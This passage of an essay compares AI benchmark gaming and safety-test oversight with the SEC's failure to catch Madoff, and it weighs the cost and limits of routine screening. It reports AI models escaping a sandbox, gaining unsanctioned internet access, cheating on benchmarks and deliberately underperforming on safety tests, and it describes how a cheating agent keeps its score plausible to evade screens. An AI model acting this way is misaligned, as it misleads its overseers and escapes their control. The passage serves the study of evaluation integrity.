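A developer that takes a suspicious result seriously may have to delay a release or publish a lower score, while its rivals do neither. Branford and Kraft point out that top scores bring downloads, citations and public trust. They think benchmarks with known flaws stay in use partly because nothing better has replaced them. Regulation can also increase reliance on benchmarks. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to be benchmarked for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

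*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a post in which OpenAI said that pausing its work had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that a developer holding back alone can lose ground. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that chief executive Sam Altman talked to staff in September about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, though agreement might be difficult.

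OpenAI did pause some of its work. In August, Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company had stopped frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cited early evidence that Astra might have reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability as a reason. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

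These pauses were short, and OpenAI had launched Astra by 11 September, less than a month after the first pause began. Still, OpenAI gave something up by pausing, which is better evidence of its willingness to act than a statement of principles. The SEC, by comparison, closed examinations of Madoff while its staff still had unanswered questions.

Other organisations have acted on their own errors. Epoch AI corrected its benchmark and published the scale of the problem, even though this cast doubt on its earlier scores. AISI disclosed that its monitoring had been inadequate. It plans an outside review by METR, has begun checking past tests for similar behaviour, and is introducing monitoring that can block an agent during a run. Neither organisation sells AI models, so admitting these errors was embarrassing but did not lose them customers.

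But OpenAI's pauses followed visible incidents, such as a model reaching a system it shouldn't have. A safety result that merely looks too clean creates no emergency. Nobody outside the company is complaining, and the people who would have to investigate the result often hoped for it. Madoff's returns likewise gave his investors no urgent reason to investigate until they needed their money.

Formal requirements might help because they would require developers to investigate even when nothing has gone wrong. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to document their safety evidence before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company says it is still working towards a full safety case, meaning a rigorous argument backed by evidence. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) already has sections on outside testing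 and on whether the model deliberately underperformed in tests of chemical and biological risks. In both cases the developer writes the document, so its value depends on how much of the evidence outsiders can check.

### Routine screening and the deceivers it would miss

The argument for using these flags routinely is mostly about cost. Suppose a customer would lose $100,000 by relying on a gamed score. Running the physics test five more times under varied conditions would cost about $580. If the reruns reliably exposed gaming, they would be worth the money whenever the probability of gaming was above about 0.6%, so even a flag that is wrong 99 times out of 100 would justify them. The SEC could not check Yorkville this way, because a fund's performance cannot be rerun.

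Routine screening also limits cheats who know about it. An agent that would have failed 60 questions can cheat on ten of them and keep its score plausible, but it can't cheat on all 60. Cheating on ten may still change which model ranks first, but it can't make a weak model look excellent. Screening doesn't limit cheating this way on safety tests, because a perfect score on those is plausible.

The opposing argument is that the flags will mainly catch clumsy deceivers, while the skilled ones matter more. A developer that fixes whatever its screens detect will gradually remove the clumsy cases, so any remaining deception will be the kind the screens miss. People may then trust a clean result more than they should, as investors did when Madoff told them the SEC had examined him.

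This objection is a good reason not to treat a clean screen as proof of safety. It is a weak argument against screening itself, because most of the cheating that testers found in 2026 was clumsy but still distorted published scores. Testers do need some idea of what their methods miss, and here they have an advantage over fraud investigators. *No general method to detect fraud* describes a bank that kept sending its own employees fake phishing emails until they learned to distrust links. Nobody can run a harmless version of Madoff's fraud to test whether the SEC would notice, but researchers can deliberately build deceptive models and count how many the investigators catch, as they did in the auditing game.
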